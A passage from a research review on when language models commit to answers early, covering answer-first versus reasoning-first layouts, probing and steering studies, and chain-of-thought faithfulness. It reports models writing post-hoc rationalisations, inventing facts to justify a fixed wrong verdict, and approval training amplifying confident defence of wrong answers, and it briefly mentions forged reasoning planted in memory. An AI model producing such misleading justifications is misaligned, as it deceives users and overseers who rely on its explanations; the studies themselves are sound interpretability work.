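LLaDA also usually answered without waiting for its reasoning. On the two easier levels, which make up 63% of the problems, it filled in the answer by about step 13 even when it could choose the order. On the hardest level it waited, but got only one of 109 problems right. So waiting could have helped much only on the third level, which is about a quarter of the test.

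A third model, Dream 7B, also uses diffusion, but its developers started from the weights of a left-to-right model. On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, putting the reasoning before the answer improved accuracy by about 67 percentage points for Qwen, 46 for Dream and 2 for LLaDA. Dream could have filled in its answer last even when the answer came first in the text, so its large drop in accuracy in that case suggests that it inherited a dependence on left-to-right order from its training.

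Diffusion models can also have the reverse problem, where the reasoning comes first on the page but the model settles on an answer before finishing the reasoning. *Answer First, Reason Later* (2026) describes this on maths problems. In a layout with a marked space for the answer, delaying the text in that space improved accuracy for all three models tested, compared with delaying a similar part of the reasoning. The layout made early answers more likely, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere. Still, this is fairly direct evidence that committing early lowers accuracy, because the two conditions used the same layout and differed only in timing.

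### Where the order makes little difference

Fact-checking gives a very different result. Devasier (2026), in *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, gave three models real claims together with evidence, and asked for a verdict of true or false and a short justification:

| Model | Right, verdict first | Right, justification first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.7% | 72.5% |
| LLaDA 8B | 86.2% | 89.0% |
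| Qwen3 8B, with a chain of thought | 89.5% | 88.0% |

Differences this small, from single runs on about 500 claims, could easily be due to chance. The task probably explains why they are small. The evidence is already in the prompt and there are only two possible verdicts, so a model may have little to reason through. LLaDA settled on its verdict within the first few generation steps, whether the justification came before or after it, then filled in the justification.

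When Devasier kept the verdict blank until LLaDA had written half of the justification, accuracy fell from 86.2% to 79.2%. Keeping it blank until 90% was written lowered accuracy to 71.9%. LLaDA often had the right verdict early and changed it as errors built up in the justification. The limit of 64 tokens for the whole response may have made this worse, since it left little room for careful reasoning.

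Devasier also ran the closest thing to a snowballing test in any of these studies. He fixed the wrong verdict in place and had LLaDA write a justification around it. In 44% of cases, the justification contradicted the verdict and supported the right one. In the other 56%, it supported the wrong verdict, usually with bad logic (37%) and sometimes with invented facts (13%). One true claim was that Amy Coney Barrett joined the US Supreme Court after her confirmation on 26 October 2020. With the verdict fixed as false, LLaDA wrote that the date was wrong and that the confirmation was on 26 September, though the evidence contained no dates. Devasier didn't ask LLaDA about these inventions separately, so it's unclear whether they count as snowballed claims.

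In some tasks, answering first works better. In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models to choose a driving direction from camera images and measured their performance with an F1 score, which combines missed and mistaken decisions on a scale from 0 to 100. Compared with giving no reasoning, reasoning first raised the weakest model's score from 63.73 to 68.89 but lowered the strongest model's score from 73.49 to 72.14. A version of the strongest model that decided first and explained afterwards scored 74.50.

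Those versions were trained differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the order. A better test used one model trained on an equal mixture of both formats. It scored 71.71 when it reasoned first and 74.04 when it decided first. The difference is small, but well above the reported variation of about 0.1.

Lin and colleagues also showed why reasoning can hurt. When they replaced the strongest model's reasoning with an unrelated passage, its score fell from 72.14 to 11.84. When they kept the reasoning but randomly reversed the directions in it, the score was 16.80. The image hadn't changed, but the model's decisions followed the text. The prefix therefore still has influence when the model reasons first, but the decision now depends on the reasoning rather than the reasoning on the decision. This is an improvement only if the reasoning is more reliable than an immediate decision.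 Shorter reasoning, limited to what mattered for the decision, raised the score to 73.85, slightly better than no reasoning.

The pattern extends beyond driving. A robot-control model succeeded in 62.0% of tasks without reasoning, 67.1% when it reasoned first, and 69.2% when it acted first and explained afterwards. So the explanations helped in training, even though they came too late to affect the action. Two models that answer questions about video also scored 1 to 4 points higher on each of three benchmarks when they answered first, with no extra training.

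These tasks depend largely on recognising what is in an image, whereas ReasonOrderQA requires intermediate results that the model can reuse once it has written them down. A written description of a junction contains no information beyond what is already in the image, and it can introduce mistakes.

An accurate answer doesn't guarantee an accurate explanation, so comparing answering first with reasoning first only on the accuracy of the answers can miss inaccurate explanations. In *Exploring MLLMs Perception of Network Visualization Principles* (Miller, Wallinger and colleagues, 2025), models chose the better of two drawings of a network, then explained the choice. In a small side test, answering first was slightly more accurate than reasoning first. But when a model cited a feature such as evenly spaced points, the drawing it chose was better on that feature only slightly more often than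 chance.

### Prompts that ask for the conclusion first

Application developers often want a response to begin with its conclusion because readers prefer that. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* tests how this can make answers worse, using a single question. The user wants to wash their car at a car wash 100 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there.

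Claude Sonnet 4.6 said "drive" in all 100 trials when a ten-line prompt told it to describe the situation, task, action and result. It did much worse when the same instructions were part of an interview-coaching program's 60-line prompt, which also told it to lead with specifics. With that prompt, it passed none of 20 trials with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another. Extended thinking was off in all of these trials.

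The study attributes the error to answering before reasoning, and one response from a separate trial seems to support this. It began "Short answer: Walk", went through the four steps, stated that the car had to be at the car wash, and ended by recommending driving. The explanation corrected the wrong early answer instead of justifying it, so this isn't an example of snowballing.

The main trials suggest that the order of answer and reasoning was not the only cause. The study checked whether each response mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash. With the first profile, none of the 20 did, and with the second, 7 did. If the order were the only problem, the model should often have recognized this in its reasoning after the answer, as it did in the separate trial. The long prompt probably prevented some of the reasoning altogether, perhaps because it specified 30 to 60 words for most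 answers. The two prompts differ in too many ways to show how much of the drop came from stating the conclusion first.

### Structured outputs

Developers often have a model respond in JSON, a text format with named fields. If the "answer" field comes before the "reason" field, a model that generates text left to right has to write the answer before it can reason. Developers can avoid this by reversing the fields or by letting the model reason freely before it fills them in. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) compares these two approaches and a third that adds the JSON in a separate step. All three put the reasoning first, so the comparison can show the effect of format but not of order.

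Liang, Rippe and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions*, swapped the order of the reasoning and the answer and kept the rest of the prompt the same. They tested two models of about seven billion parameters that take images as input, Qwen2.5-VL and the older LLaVA-1.5. On sentences that contradicted an image, reasoning first raised Qwen's F1 score from 52.1 to 79.2 compared with answering first, but lowered LLaVA's from 75.6 to 62.4. After training on examples with explanations in both orders, the difference almost vanished for Qwen (87.4 reasoning first, 88.4 answering first) and shrank to about three points for LLaVA.

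Some of the large effects turn out to be changes in a default guess. In one task, the model had to choose which of two images matched a caption:

| Correct image | Qwen, reasoning first | Qwen, answer first |
|---|---|---|
| First | 71.5% | 42.5% |
| Second | 55.5% | 82.5% |
| Average | 63.5% | 62.5% |

Each row on its own suggests a difference of about 28 points, but the differences are in opposite directions. Qwen tended to choose the second image when it answered before reasoning, and leaned slightly towards the first image when it reasoned before answering. Its ability to tell the images apart barely changed. The early tests on primes had the same problem.

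Reasoning first also caused more formatting errors. For example, Qwen more often wrapped its JSON in extra characters or refused all the options, so a response could count as wrong even if the reasoning was good. Training largely removed these errors.

Diffusion models can fill in JSON fields in any order, but the software that enforces the format may require the fields to appear in a fixed order. *DConstrain* (2026) tested removing that restriction on 2,495 function-calling tasks, in which a model has to produce a valid command for another program. Accuracy rose by about 9 percentage points for LLaDA2.2 and about 44 for DiffusionGemma, bringing both to nearly 82%. These fields hold the parts of a command, not an answer and its reasons, so the result shows that a fixed order can reduce accuracy but not that early answers are the cause.

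### Automated judges

Developers also use language models as judges to compare two responses and choose the better one. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) had judges explain their reasoning before giving a verdict, then repeated the test but told them to give only the verdict. Without the explanation, the judgements were less consistent in most cases. This result is also relevant to judges that give their verdict before explaining it, because a model that writes from left to right can't use an explanation it hasn't written yet.

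Some evaluation software reads the verdict from the probabilities of the judge model's first token, without letting the judge write anything. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, found that this method fails when the judge would normally have begun with something other than a verdict. Three Qwen3 judges began that way on 12% to 49% of pairs, but Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5-mini did so on fewer than 3%.

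Villuri and colleagues took 924 such pairs and swapped the order of the two responses. The verdict read from the first token changed 89.7% of the time, so the judge was nearly always choosing a position rather than a particular response. When the judge could write before giving its verdict, it changed 47.5% of the time, which is much better but still poor.

Accuracy changed by less than one point in seven of ten conditions. This can happen because a judge that always picks the first response is right half the time if the better response is equally likely to be in either place, and a judge that writes its reasoning first may do little better on pairs it finds difficult. Comparing only accuracy would have missed most of the effect of forcing an early verdict.

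Sometimes a judge gave a verdict and then reasoned its way to the other one, so, as in the car wash example, an explanation doesn't have to defend the answer before it. But such reversals seem to be uncommon. They happened on 0% to 5.5% of pairs, depending on the judge.

### Hidden reasoning before a visible answer

Reasoning models complicate all of these comparisons, because the visible reply can begin with an answer even though the model has already written a long chain of thought. The application may hide that text from the user, but it is still part of the prefix. For a question q, hidden reasoning h and an answer a, the relevant probabilities change as follows:

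| | Answer | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden reasoning, answer first | P(a given q) | P(explanation given q and a) |
| Hidden reasoning, answer first | P(a given q and h) | P(explanation given q, h and a) |

An answer at the top of the reply therefore no longer shows that the model committed to it early. In Devasier's fact-checking test, Qwen3 8B had its chain of thought switched on, so it could work out a verdict before writing either field. Its scores were similar whichever field came first, which shows that the layout of the reply mattered little, but not that Qwen3 could have done without the reasoning.

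A user who sees only the reply can't tell where a mistake began. If an invented flight in the hidden reasoning led to the wrong answer, the visible explanation may just repeat it, or may give reasons that weren't in the hidden reasoning. A researcher would need to see the hidden reasoning to find out which claim came first. A separate check of the claim would have to leave out both that reasoning and the visible answer. None of the newer studies on the order of reasoning and answer ran such a check, so it is unknown how often a reasoning model's wrong answers come with snowballed claims.

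Hidden reasoning also helps only when the model does it. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* notes that setting a temperature through Anthropic's developer interface disabled extended thinking in Sonnet 4.6. A developer who sets a temperature and also asks for the conclusion first makes the model answer before it has written any reasoning.

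## Early commitment inside the reasoning itself

A model that reasons before answering can still commit early in two ways. It can write reasoning to justify an answer it has already settled on, or it can get the first step wrong and follow it to a wrong conclusion.

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) tests for post-hoc reasoning by cutting off the chain of thought after each sentence and having the model answer immediately. If later sentences don't change the answer, it was probably already determined before the model wrote them.

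### Predicting the answer before the reasoning

That test uses only the text. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) looked at models' activations just before the reasoning began. They tested five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, none of them a reasoning model, on four kinds of yes/no question: whether a sentence contained an anachronism, whether an action was socially acceptable, whether a sentence about sport was plausible, and whether a statement followed from clues about an ordering. Every prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:".

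The researchers recorded the activations at the final colon and subtracted one average from another:

probe direction = average before responses that ended in "yes" − average before responses that ended in "no"

The closer the activations for a new question lie to this direction, the more likely the model is to end with "yes". AUC measures how well this predicts the answer, as the probability that activations for a question the model will answer "yes" lie closer to the direction than those for one it will answer "no", so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

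Cox and colleagues also took 50 correct responses for each model and task and replaced the reasoning, either with an ellipsis or with an edited version that implied the opposite answer. The percentages below are averages over the five models:

| Task | Probe AUC, lowest to highest | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Answers changed by removing the reasoning | Answers changed by wrong reasoning |
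|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988 to 1.000 | 78.4% | 79.6% | 7.2% | 68.0% |
| Social norms | 0.993 to 0.998 | 85.8% | 85.6% | 0.8% | 18.4% |
| Sport | 0.808 to 0.961 | 72.2% | 81.5% | 24.0% | 35.6% |
| Logical deduction | 0.688 to 0.878 | 68.6% | 78.2% | 6.4% | 32.4% |

The answer was easiest to predict on the two tasks where reasoning barely changed accuracy and hardest on logical deduction, where reasoning added about ten points. This is the expected pattern if the models worked out the logic answers while writing but had the other answers before they started.

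Cox and colleagues treat the small effect of removing the reasoning as direct evidence that the models had formed their answers in advance. The logical deduction results give a reason to doubt this, because removing the reasoning changed few answers there too, even though the probe was at its weakest. A model may be able to work out an answer when it has to give one, without the written reasoning or an earlier commitment.

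### Pushing a model towards the wrong answer

To test whether the probe direction affects the answer, the researchers added it to the activations while the model wrote, pushing correct "no" answers towards "yes" and correct "yes" answers towards "no". As a control, they pushed equally hard in a random direction at right angles to the first. The probe direction flipped more answers than the random one for every model and task. The random pushes also flipped quite a few, which isn't surprising, since a model that could no longer reason would still get half of these questions wrong by guessing.

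Some of the models then invented facts to fit the new answer. In one example about the footballer Lionel Messi, the model started from a true premise and answered correctly when undisturbed, but wrote that Messi is a basketball player when pushed towards "yes". Other responses stated the facts correctly but drew the wrong conclusion. Gemma 2 2B restated that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, then called that statement implausible.

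Cox and colleagues had GPT-5-mini sort the flipped responses and checked its consistency on a random sample of 200. In that sample, it labelled 47 responses as having false premises that logically supported the wrong answer, 40 as having true premises but a conclusion that didn't follow, and 108 as having both faults. The first group, which most resembles snowballing, made up less than a quarter of the sample. Its boundary is also unclear, because a second run moved 13 of the 47 into the incoherent group.

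The researchers also kept steering the model while it wrote its final answer, so some answers may have flipped because the steering changed them directly, rather than changing a decision made before the reasoning.

The same methods worked much less well on GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model. The probe was considerably weaker on every task except anachronisms, where its AUC was above 0.9. Steering flipped hardly more answers than the random control, and it had little effect even on anachronisms. Cox and colleagues suggest that reasoning models do more of their deciding in the chain of thought.

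Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, got a different result with two other reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. They studied the decision to call an outside tool, such as a search function. Before the model had written any reasoning, a probe predicted this decision with an AUC above 0.9 for both models on both benchmarks. At the strongest setting, steering reversed 11% to 79% of decisions, depending on the model, benchmark and direction, while steering along an unrelated direction reversed none.

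After steering, the model often made excuses in its reasoning for the new decision. In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", but its only tool was for setting the volume. Before steering, the model correctly said that it couldn't play music. After steering, it again noticed that the tool didn't fit the request, but it reasoned that the user might want the song and that the volume tool was what it had, and set the volume to 100.

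The type of decision may explain part of the disagreement with the GPT-OSS result. Whether to call a tool depends largely on whether the prompt lists a suitable one, and in one of the two benchmarks the list can be empty, so a model can often decide without much computation. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, and could predict the final answer much earlier on easy recall questions than on hard science questions. Stopping the reasoning once a probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on the easy set and up to 30% on the hard one, with similar accuracy. Early commitment in these models seems to be most common on questions they can answer without much reasoning, and it does harm only when the early answer is wrong.

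### Contradictory answers with plausible reasons

Steering a model creates the error being studied. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, instead looked for post-hoc reasoning without interfering with the model. They asked whether X was larger than Y and, in a separate session, whether Y was larger than X. The comparisons covered things such as film release dates and the locations of places, and the prompt told the model to reason step by step before answering. Answering "yes" to both questions, or "no" to both, is a contradiction.

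One pair of questions concerned the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the river was south of the salt flat, it answered no in 198 of 200 responses, reasoning correctly that India is in the northern hemisphere. When they asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, the correct answer was yes, but it answered no in 126 of 200. One of those responses gave the reason that places on different continents aren't south of each other in any practical sense. The model had correctly placed the river in India and the salt flat in Argentina both times, so the wrong answers weren't due to missing those facts.

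The full test had 4,834 pairs, with ten responses to each question. A pair counted only if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Across similar questions, its answers leaned towards "yes" or "no" by at least 5%.
- The question it did worse on was one where that lean would give the wrong answer.

These conditions exclude most contradictions that come from random variation. The rate was 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.42% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but only 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1, 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short chain of thought. Letting Claude reason for up to 64,000 tokens instead of 1,024 raised its rate slightly. With the short limit, it declined to answer many questions for lack of information, and with the long one it sometimes made up a reason to answer yes or no.

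The low rates may be inaccurate because an ambiguous question can look like a contradiction. Better filtering of such questions reduced the range from 3.2–19.6% in earlier versions of the study to 0.04–13.5%. The researchers estimate that about 2% of the remaining data is ambiguous, which is more than enough to affect comparisons among the best models. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates for late-2026 models are unknown.

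A contradiction doesn't prove that the model chose its answer first, because changing the wording might change which facts it recalls, and those facts might lead it to a different answer. Different recall could explain the pairs in which the model changed its facts but not its argument, such as by giving two release dates for one film. These made up a median of 52% of pairs among models with at least 30 contradictory pairs. But in a median of 18% of pairs, the model kept its facts and changed only its argument, as Gemini did with the river. Arcuschin and colleagues also found that they could partly detect the lean towards yes or no from the model's activations before the reasoning began. They consider post-hoc reasoning the better explanation but don't claim to have established cause and effect.

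### Reasoning written from a known answer

A researcher who gives the model the answer can be sure that it came before the reasoning. Developers sometimes do this to make training data. When they have a question and a good answer but no reasoning, they show a model both and have it write the steps in between.

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, measured how much such reasoning depends on the answer. One measure counts the answer's distinctive words that appear in the reasoning, and another calculates how much easier the reasoning makes it to predict the answer. A third follows the writing token by token:

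trajectory anchoring = average of (entropy without the answer − entropy with the answer)

A high score means that the next token is much more predictable when the answer is given, so the answer influences the text even if it never appears there.

Peng and colleagues tried to fix this by telling Qwen3-4B-Thinking not to reveal the answer until the end. The reasoning then contained fewer of the answer's words, but trajectory anchoring went up. The researchers suggest that a model has to keep track of an answer to avoid it. Whatever the cause, a reader can't rule out post-hoc reasoning by checking that the answer doesn't appear early. Having the model first write an outline of abstract steps, such as "plan", "retrieve" and "infer", reduced all three measures. Models trained on reasoning produced this way scored up to 10 points higher than models trained on reasoning written under the instruction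 to withhold the answer.

Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, used supplied answers to build a test for detectors. They trained OLMo-3-7B-Think to write ordinary reasoning for tasks such as date calculations while the prompt already contained the correct answer. A good detector should recognise that this model doesn't need its reasoning. Their main measure uses surprise, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives its answer:

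necessity = (surprise without reasoning − surprise with reasoning) ÷ (surprise without reasoning + surprise with reasoning)

A score of 0 means the reasoning makes no difference, and a score near 1 means it makes the answer far less surprising. Two more measures involve paraphrasing the reasoning or replacing it with reasoning about an unrelated task. These help distinguish post-hoc reasoning from reasoning that hides information in its wording, and from reasoning that is only filler while the model computes internally.

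A high necessity score does not mean the model needed the reasoning to reach its answer. If reasoning raises the probability of an answer from 10% to 90%, necessity is 0.91. If it raises the probability from 90% to 99%, necessity is still 0.83, although the model would nearly always have given that answer anyway. The test case is also easier to detect than the real problem, because the trained model can copy the answer from the prompt, whereas an answer the model settles on by itself has no visible source.

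### Why a predictable answer can still change

Reasoning can affect an answer even when a probe can predict that answer beforehand. In the anachronism results, the probe predicted the answers almost perfectly before the reasoning began, yet inserting wrong reasoning changed 68% of them. An answer can be predictable because the model usually reasons its way to it, or because it is a first guess that nothing has yet overturned.

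In the middle of a chain of thought, a probe may also detect the candidate the model is about to name instead of the one it will finally choose, because the model has to name candidates to compare them. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, separated the two using puzzles with several candidates. They selected responses that ended correctly but named a wrong candidate first. Just before Qwen3.5-4B wrote the wrong name, a probe identified that name 96.6% of the time. A second probe, trained to predict the final answer, was right 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% for guessing.

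The final answer became easy to predict only just before the model wrote it. Prediction accuracy was at chance 16 tokens before the answer first appeared in the conclusion and 85.7% one token before. But Han and colleagues found the reverse in Qwen3-8B with chain of thought switched on, where the final answer was easier to predict than the next candidate. The two tests used different models, questions and types of probe, so it isn't clear which difference mattered.

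This objection is less serious for the probe that Cox and colleagues used, because at the colon the model isn't about to name an answer. But it's unclear what the probe's direction represents. When the researchers translated it into words, they mostly found general concepts such as "impossible", not answer labels. A model might have an early impression that a sentence is implausible and then use it in its reasoning.

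*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) compares what a probe can read in arithmetic tasks with the answer the model favours when asked directly. The probe could read information about carried digits at the prompt, but the favoured answer changed considerably during the reasoning and usually became stably correct only near the end. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) draws a similar distinction for models that reason in activations instead of text, where a readable answer may still need later steps to become stable.

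If a model gives the same answer with and without reasoning, that doesn't show that its explanation is misleading. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that answers stayed the same mostly on questions where the model already had a strong belief, while unfaithful reasoning was more likely where its belief was weak.

### A wrong first step

If the answer isn't settled before the reasoning starts, the beginning of the reasoning may settle it. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this on Qwen3-8B and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, using 60 problems from AIME, a difficult school maths competition. They treated everything before the first "Alternatively" as the first step, had each model answer from that step alone, and compared this answer with the one it reached after its full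 reasoning.

When the early answer was wrong, the 7B model's final accuracy was 40% lower on average. The drop was 43% for the hardest third of the difficulty range and 33% for the easiest. Splitting the problems this way only partly controls for difficulty, because problems within a group still differ, and harder ones will produce more wrong first steps and more wrong final answers even if neither causes the other.

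A second experiment avoided this. Liao and colleagues took a correct written solution, removed the sentences that stated the final answer, and placed the rest at the start of the chain of thought. In one version they left it alone, and in the other they changed the remaining mentions of the answer by 1 or 10:

| Model | Correct after the right number | Correct after the wrong number | Fall in points |
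|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 94.8% | 28.5% | 66.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.4% | 37.0% | 34.4 |

The problem and nearly all of the text were the same, so the wrong number must have caused the fall. After the wrong number, the models wrote only 18% more tokens in one case and 2% more in the other. But the size of the effect depends on the kind of bad start a model gets, and a nearly finished solution is unusually persuasive. On LaBoR, a benchmark the same researchers built from problems with faulty first steps, accuracy across eight reasoning models fell by at most 11.4%.

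#### Beginnings from failed attempts

Two other studies used mistakes that the models had made themselves. *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* (2025) took ten failed attempts at ten different AIME problems, kept the first 15% of each, and had the same model continue each one 16 times. Accuracy was nearly 20 points lower than when the model started those problems from scratch. *Well Begun, Half Done* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) also kept the first 15% of each attempt but used successful attempts as well as failed ones. Continuing from a failed attempt lowered accuracy by up to 27.5%, and continuing from a successful one raised it by up to 20.2%.

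When researchers choose beginnings by their outcome, the failed ones will come more often from hard questions unless the researchers prevent it. *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* largely avoids this problem because it uses only questions that the model sometimes gets right and compares results on the same questions. Sun and colleagues sampled four correct and four incorrect attempts per problem. Some problems are probably too easy to give four failures or too hard to give four successes, so part of the difference they found could come from difficulty unless every condition covered the same problems.

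Within a single question, a short calculation shows what a fall means. Let V be the share of continuations from a given beginning that succeed, and μ the average of V over all the beginnings a model writes. Fresh attempts succeed at the rate μ. Continuations from the beginnings of failed attempts succeed at the rate:

μ − (variance of V) ÷ (1 − μ)

If every beginning were equally good, the variance would be zero and there would be no fall. Selecting failures therefore produces the effect only if some beginnings are worse than others. If fresh attempts succeed 60% of the time, a fall of 20 points would require large differences, for example half of the beginnings leading to success 88% of the time and the other half only 32%.

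The calculation doesn't show what is wrong with the bad beginnings. They may contain a false claim, or they may only start on a slow or unpromising method. The second possibility could explain why accuracy recovered by at most 9.2% when Sun and colleagues added "wait" and "however" after the bad beginnings. In Tsui's experiments, adding "Wait" removed most of the self-correction blind spot, but there the word followed a specific inserted error. Those models also rarely wrote "Wait" themselves, so adding it was a bigger change than it is for reasoning models, which write it often.

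#### Sharing other attempts

*Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* proposes a remedy called LeaP, in which a model works on the same problem several times in parallel. At regular intervals, the model summarizes each attempt in up to 256 tokens, and each attempt is given the summaries of some of the others. For a 14-billion-parameter model, LeaP reduced the loss caused by a bad beginning from 19.88 points to 7.81.

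The summaries can include intermediate results, so some of this gain may come from copying a better attempt rather than noticing an error. Variety seems to help, at least in maths. On the full set of 2024 AIME problems, the same model got 64.5% right without sharing, 71.0% when each attempt was given the four summaries most similar to its own, and 77.3% when it was given the four least similar. On a set of hard science questions, though, the similar summaries worked better.

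#### A possible cause in training

Models may follow their first step so closely because their training examples do. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) trained two models, of about half a billion and one billion parameters, to find a path through a simple network. The first step was a choice between two branches, and the examples showed only the successful path, without the search that would justify it. By the end of training, the models were highly confident in their choice of branch, whether it was right or wrong.

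When the researchers reversed the solutions to start from the destination, the first step no longer required a choice, and both models became almost perfect. This resembles Bachmann and Nagarajan's argument about tasks that need planning. The networks and models were small, so the results don't establish that the same thing causes bad beginnings in long chains of thought.

### Are these snowballed claims?

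A snowballed claim supports an earlier error. When a chain of thought goes wrong at the start, later claims often depend on the error instead of supporting it. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a response that gives the remainder of 1024 divided by 33 as 29, when it is 1, and then uses 29 in later multiplications. The later results are wrong because of the first mistake, but they aren't offered as evidence for it. If the model had invented a calculation to confirm the 29, and had rejected that calculation in a new session, the calculation would be a snowballed claim. The first-step experiments measured only how often the models reached the right answer, so they can't distinguish errors that follow from the first mistake from claims invented to support it.

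The paired questions come closer to showing early commitment. If a model gives a film two different release dates in two sessions, each response is a rough check on the other. But the false date is written before the answer, so it supports an earlier error only if the model had already settled on that answer, which Arcuschin and colleagues couldn't establish.

Another part of their study did include a separate check, using correct answers to problems from the Putnam, a very hard university maths competition. They looked for steps that reached a conclusion without a valid argument. In one response, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried a single example with an exponent of 2, found that it failed, and then claimed to have examined the constraints carefully and shown that no exponent of 2 or more could work. In a new chat, the same model called this step obviously invalid. DeepSeek-R1 also rejected its own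 bad steps. These claims meet the condition about rejection but not the one about supporting an error, because the final answers were right. In all three pairs tested, the reasoning model took such shortcuts less often than the ordinary model from the same developer.

Yu and colleagues reviewed 312 papers and reports on hallucination in reasoning models. They count an error as having spread only if later steps depend on a confirmed mistake, so several errors in a long response aren't enough. They rate the evidence that unchecked claims accumulate as limited or mixed. They found direct evidence of errors being reused in only one setting, an attack that plants forged reasoning in a system's memory. This proves that reuse is possible but not that it is common. Ordinary chains of thought that contain a wrong fact are less likely to reach the right answer, but a hard question could cause both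 the wrong fact and the wrong answer.

They recommend an experiment that plants supported, unsupported and refuted premises, varies whether the model gets an independent chance to repair them, and records whether later steps use them. The changed-number test by Liao and colleagues already has the planted error and a matched control. Researchers could trace which later steps use the wrong number, then ask the model about each of its false steps in a new session. This would show how much of the lost accuracy occurs alongside snowballed claims.

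## Whether training on human approval strengthens the effect

Most experiments so far have changed the prompt, prefix or activations of a finished model. Training on human approval could also make a model defend its wrong answers more and retract them less, if raters prefer a tidy defence to an admitted mistake and the reward model learns that preference.

Even a small preference could have a large effect. In the usual form of approval training, the language model also gets a penalty for moving away from its starting point. The best possible trade-off between score and penalty follows a simple formula:

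new probability of a response ∝ old probability × exp(score ÷ β)

Here β sets the size of the penalty. In the invented example about 9677, a model that has written "No, it is not prime" is 90 times as likely to give a factorisation as a retraction. Suppose that raters who see both versions choose the factorisation 60% of the time. A reward model that fits these choices scores the factorisation about 0.41 points higher. With β at 0.1, training to the optimum multiplies the ratio by about 58, so the model becomes about 5,200 times as likely to defend its answer as to retract it. If 60% of raters chose the retraction instead, the ratio would fall from 90 to about 1.6. Real training stops short of the optimum but shifts the ratio in the same direction. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses the same kind of amplification for agreement with the user and traces it to flaws in the preference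 data.

However, a response that retracts a wrong answer usually ends with the right one. A rater who divides 9677 by 13 in the example will see that the factorisation is false, and should then prefer the retraction. Approval training should therefore favour the defence mainly on questions where raters can't or don't check the claims.

### How people react to contradictions

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested how explanations affect people's trust in an answer. The researchers asked 308 US adults eight two-choice factual questions each, choosing questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. For each question, participants saw a response from a fictional model called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Half of Theta's responses included an explanation, and half included links to sources.

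The researchers got explanations for the wrong answers by asking ChatGPT why the wrong option was correct. ChatGPT therefore had to defend a wrong answer from the start, much like a model that has committed to one early. Nine of the twelve explanations were consistent. In the other three, the supporting details revealed the mistake. In one, ChatGPT said that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent.

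| Response with a wrong answer | Participants who agreed with it | Rating of its justification (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 73.2% | 3.36 |
| Consistent explanation | 83.3% | 5.59 |
| Inconsistent explanation | 69.7% | 5.13 |

(The figures for no explanation are averages of the results with and without sources.)

People agreed less with the inconsistent explanations and rated them lower, as the hypothesis requires. But inconsistency lowered ratings by only about half a point, and an inconsistent explanation still scored almost two points higher than no explanation. Training on these ratings would have rewarded a model much more for adding an explanation than for keeping it consistent.

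The participants also had trouble telling good explanations from bad ones. When responses had no sources, they rated explanations for wrong answers 5.51 on average and explanations for right answers 5.52. Four of the eight responses came with links, but 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. Raters who behave like this would often reward a convincing defence of a wrong answer.

Kim and colleagues didn't add or remove the contradictions, so the three questions may have differed from the rest in other ways, such as having wrong answers that were harder to believe. The model also didn't withdraw its answer in any of the three responses. Readers may see a self-contradiction as careless but an admitted and corrected mistake as honest. Participants saw one response at a time, whereas raters in approval training usually compare two. If the two responses give different answers, the rater at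 least has a warning that one of them is wrong.

All of Theta's responses began with the answer, so the experiment can't show whether people prefer that order. If they do, approval training could also encourage early commitment by rewarding the answer-first format. Kim and colleagues found that ChatGPT generally answered first and explained afterwards when given the questions without further instructions. They suggest that models explain their answers by default because people prefer longer responses, but a preference for length wouldn't by itself explain why the answer comes first.

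### What reward models score

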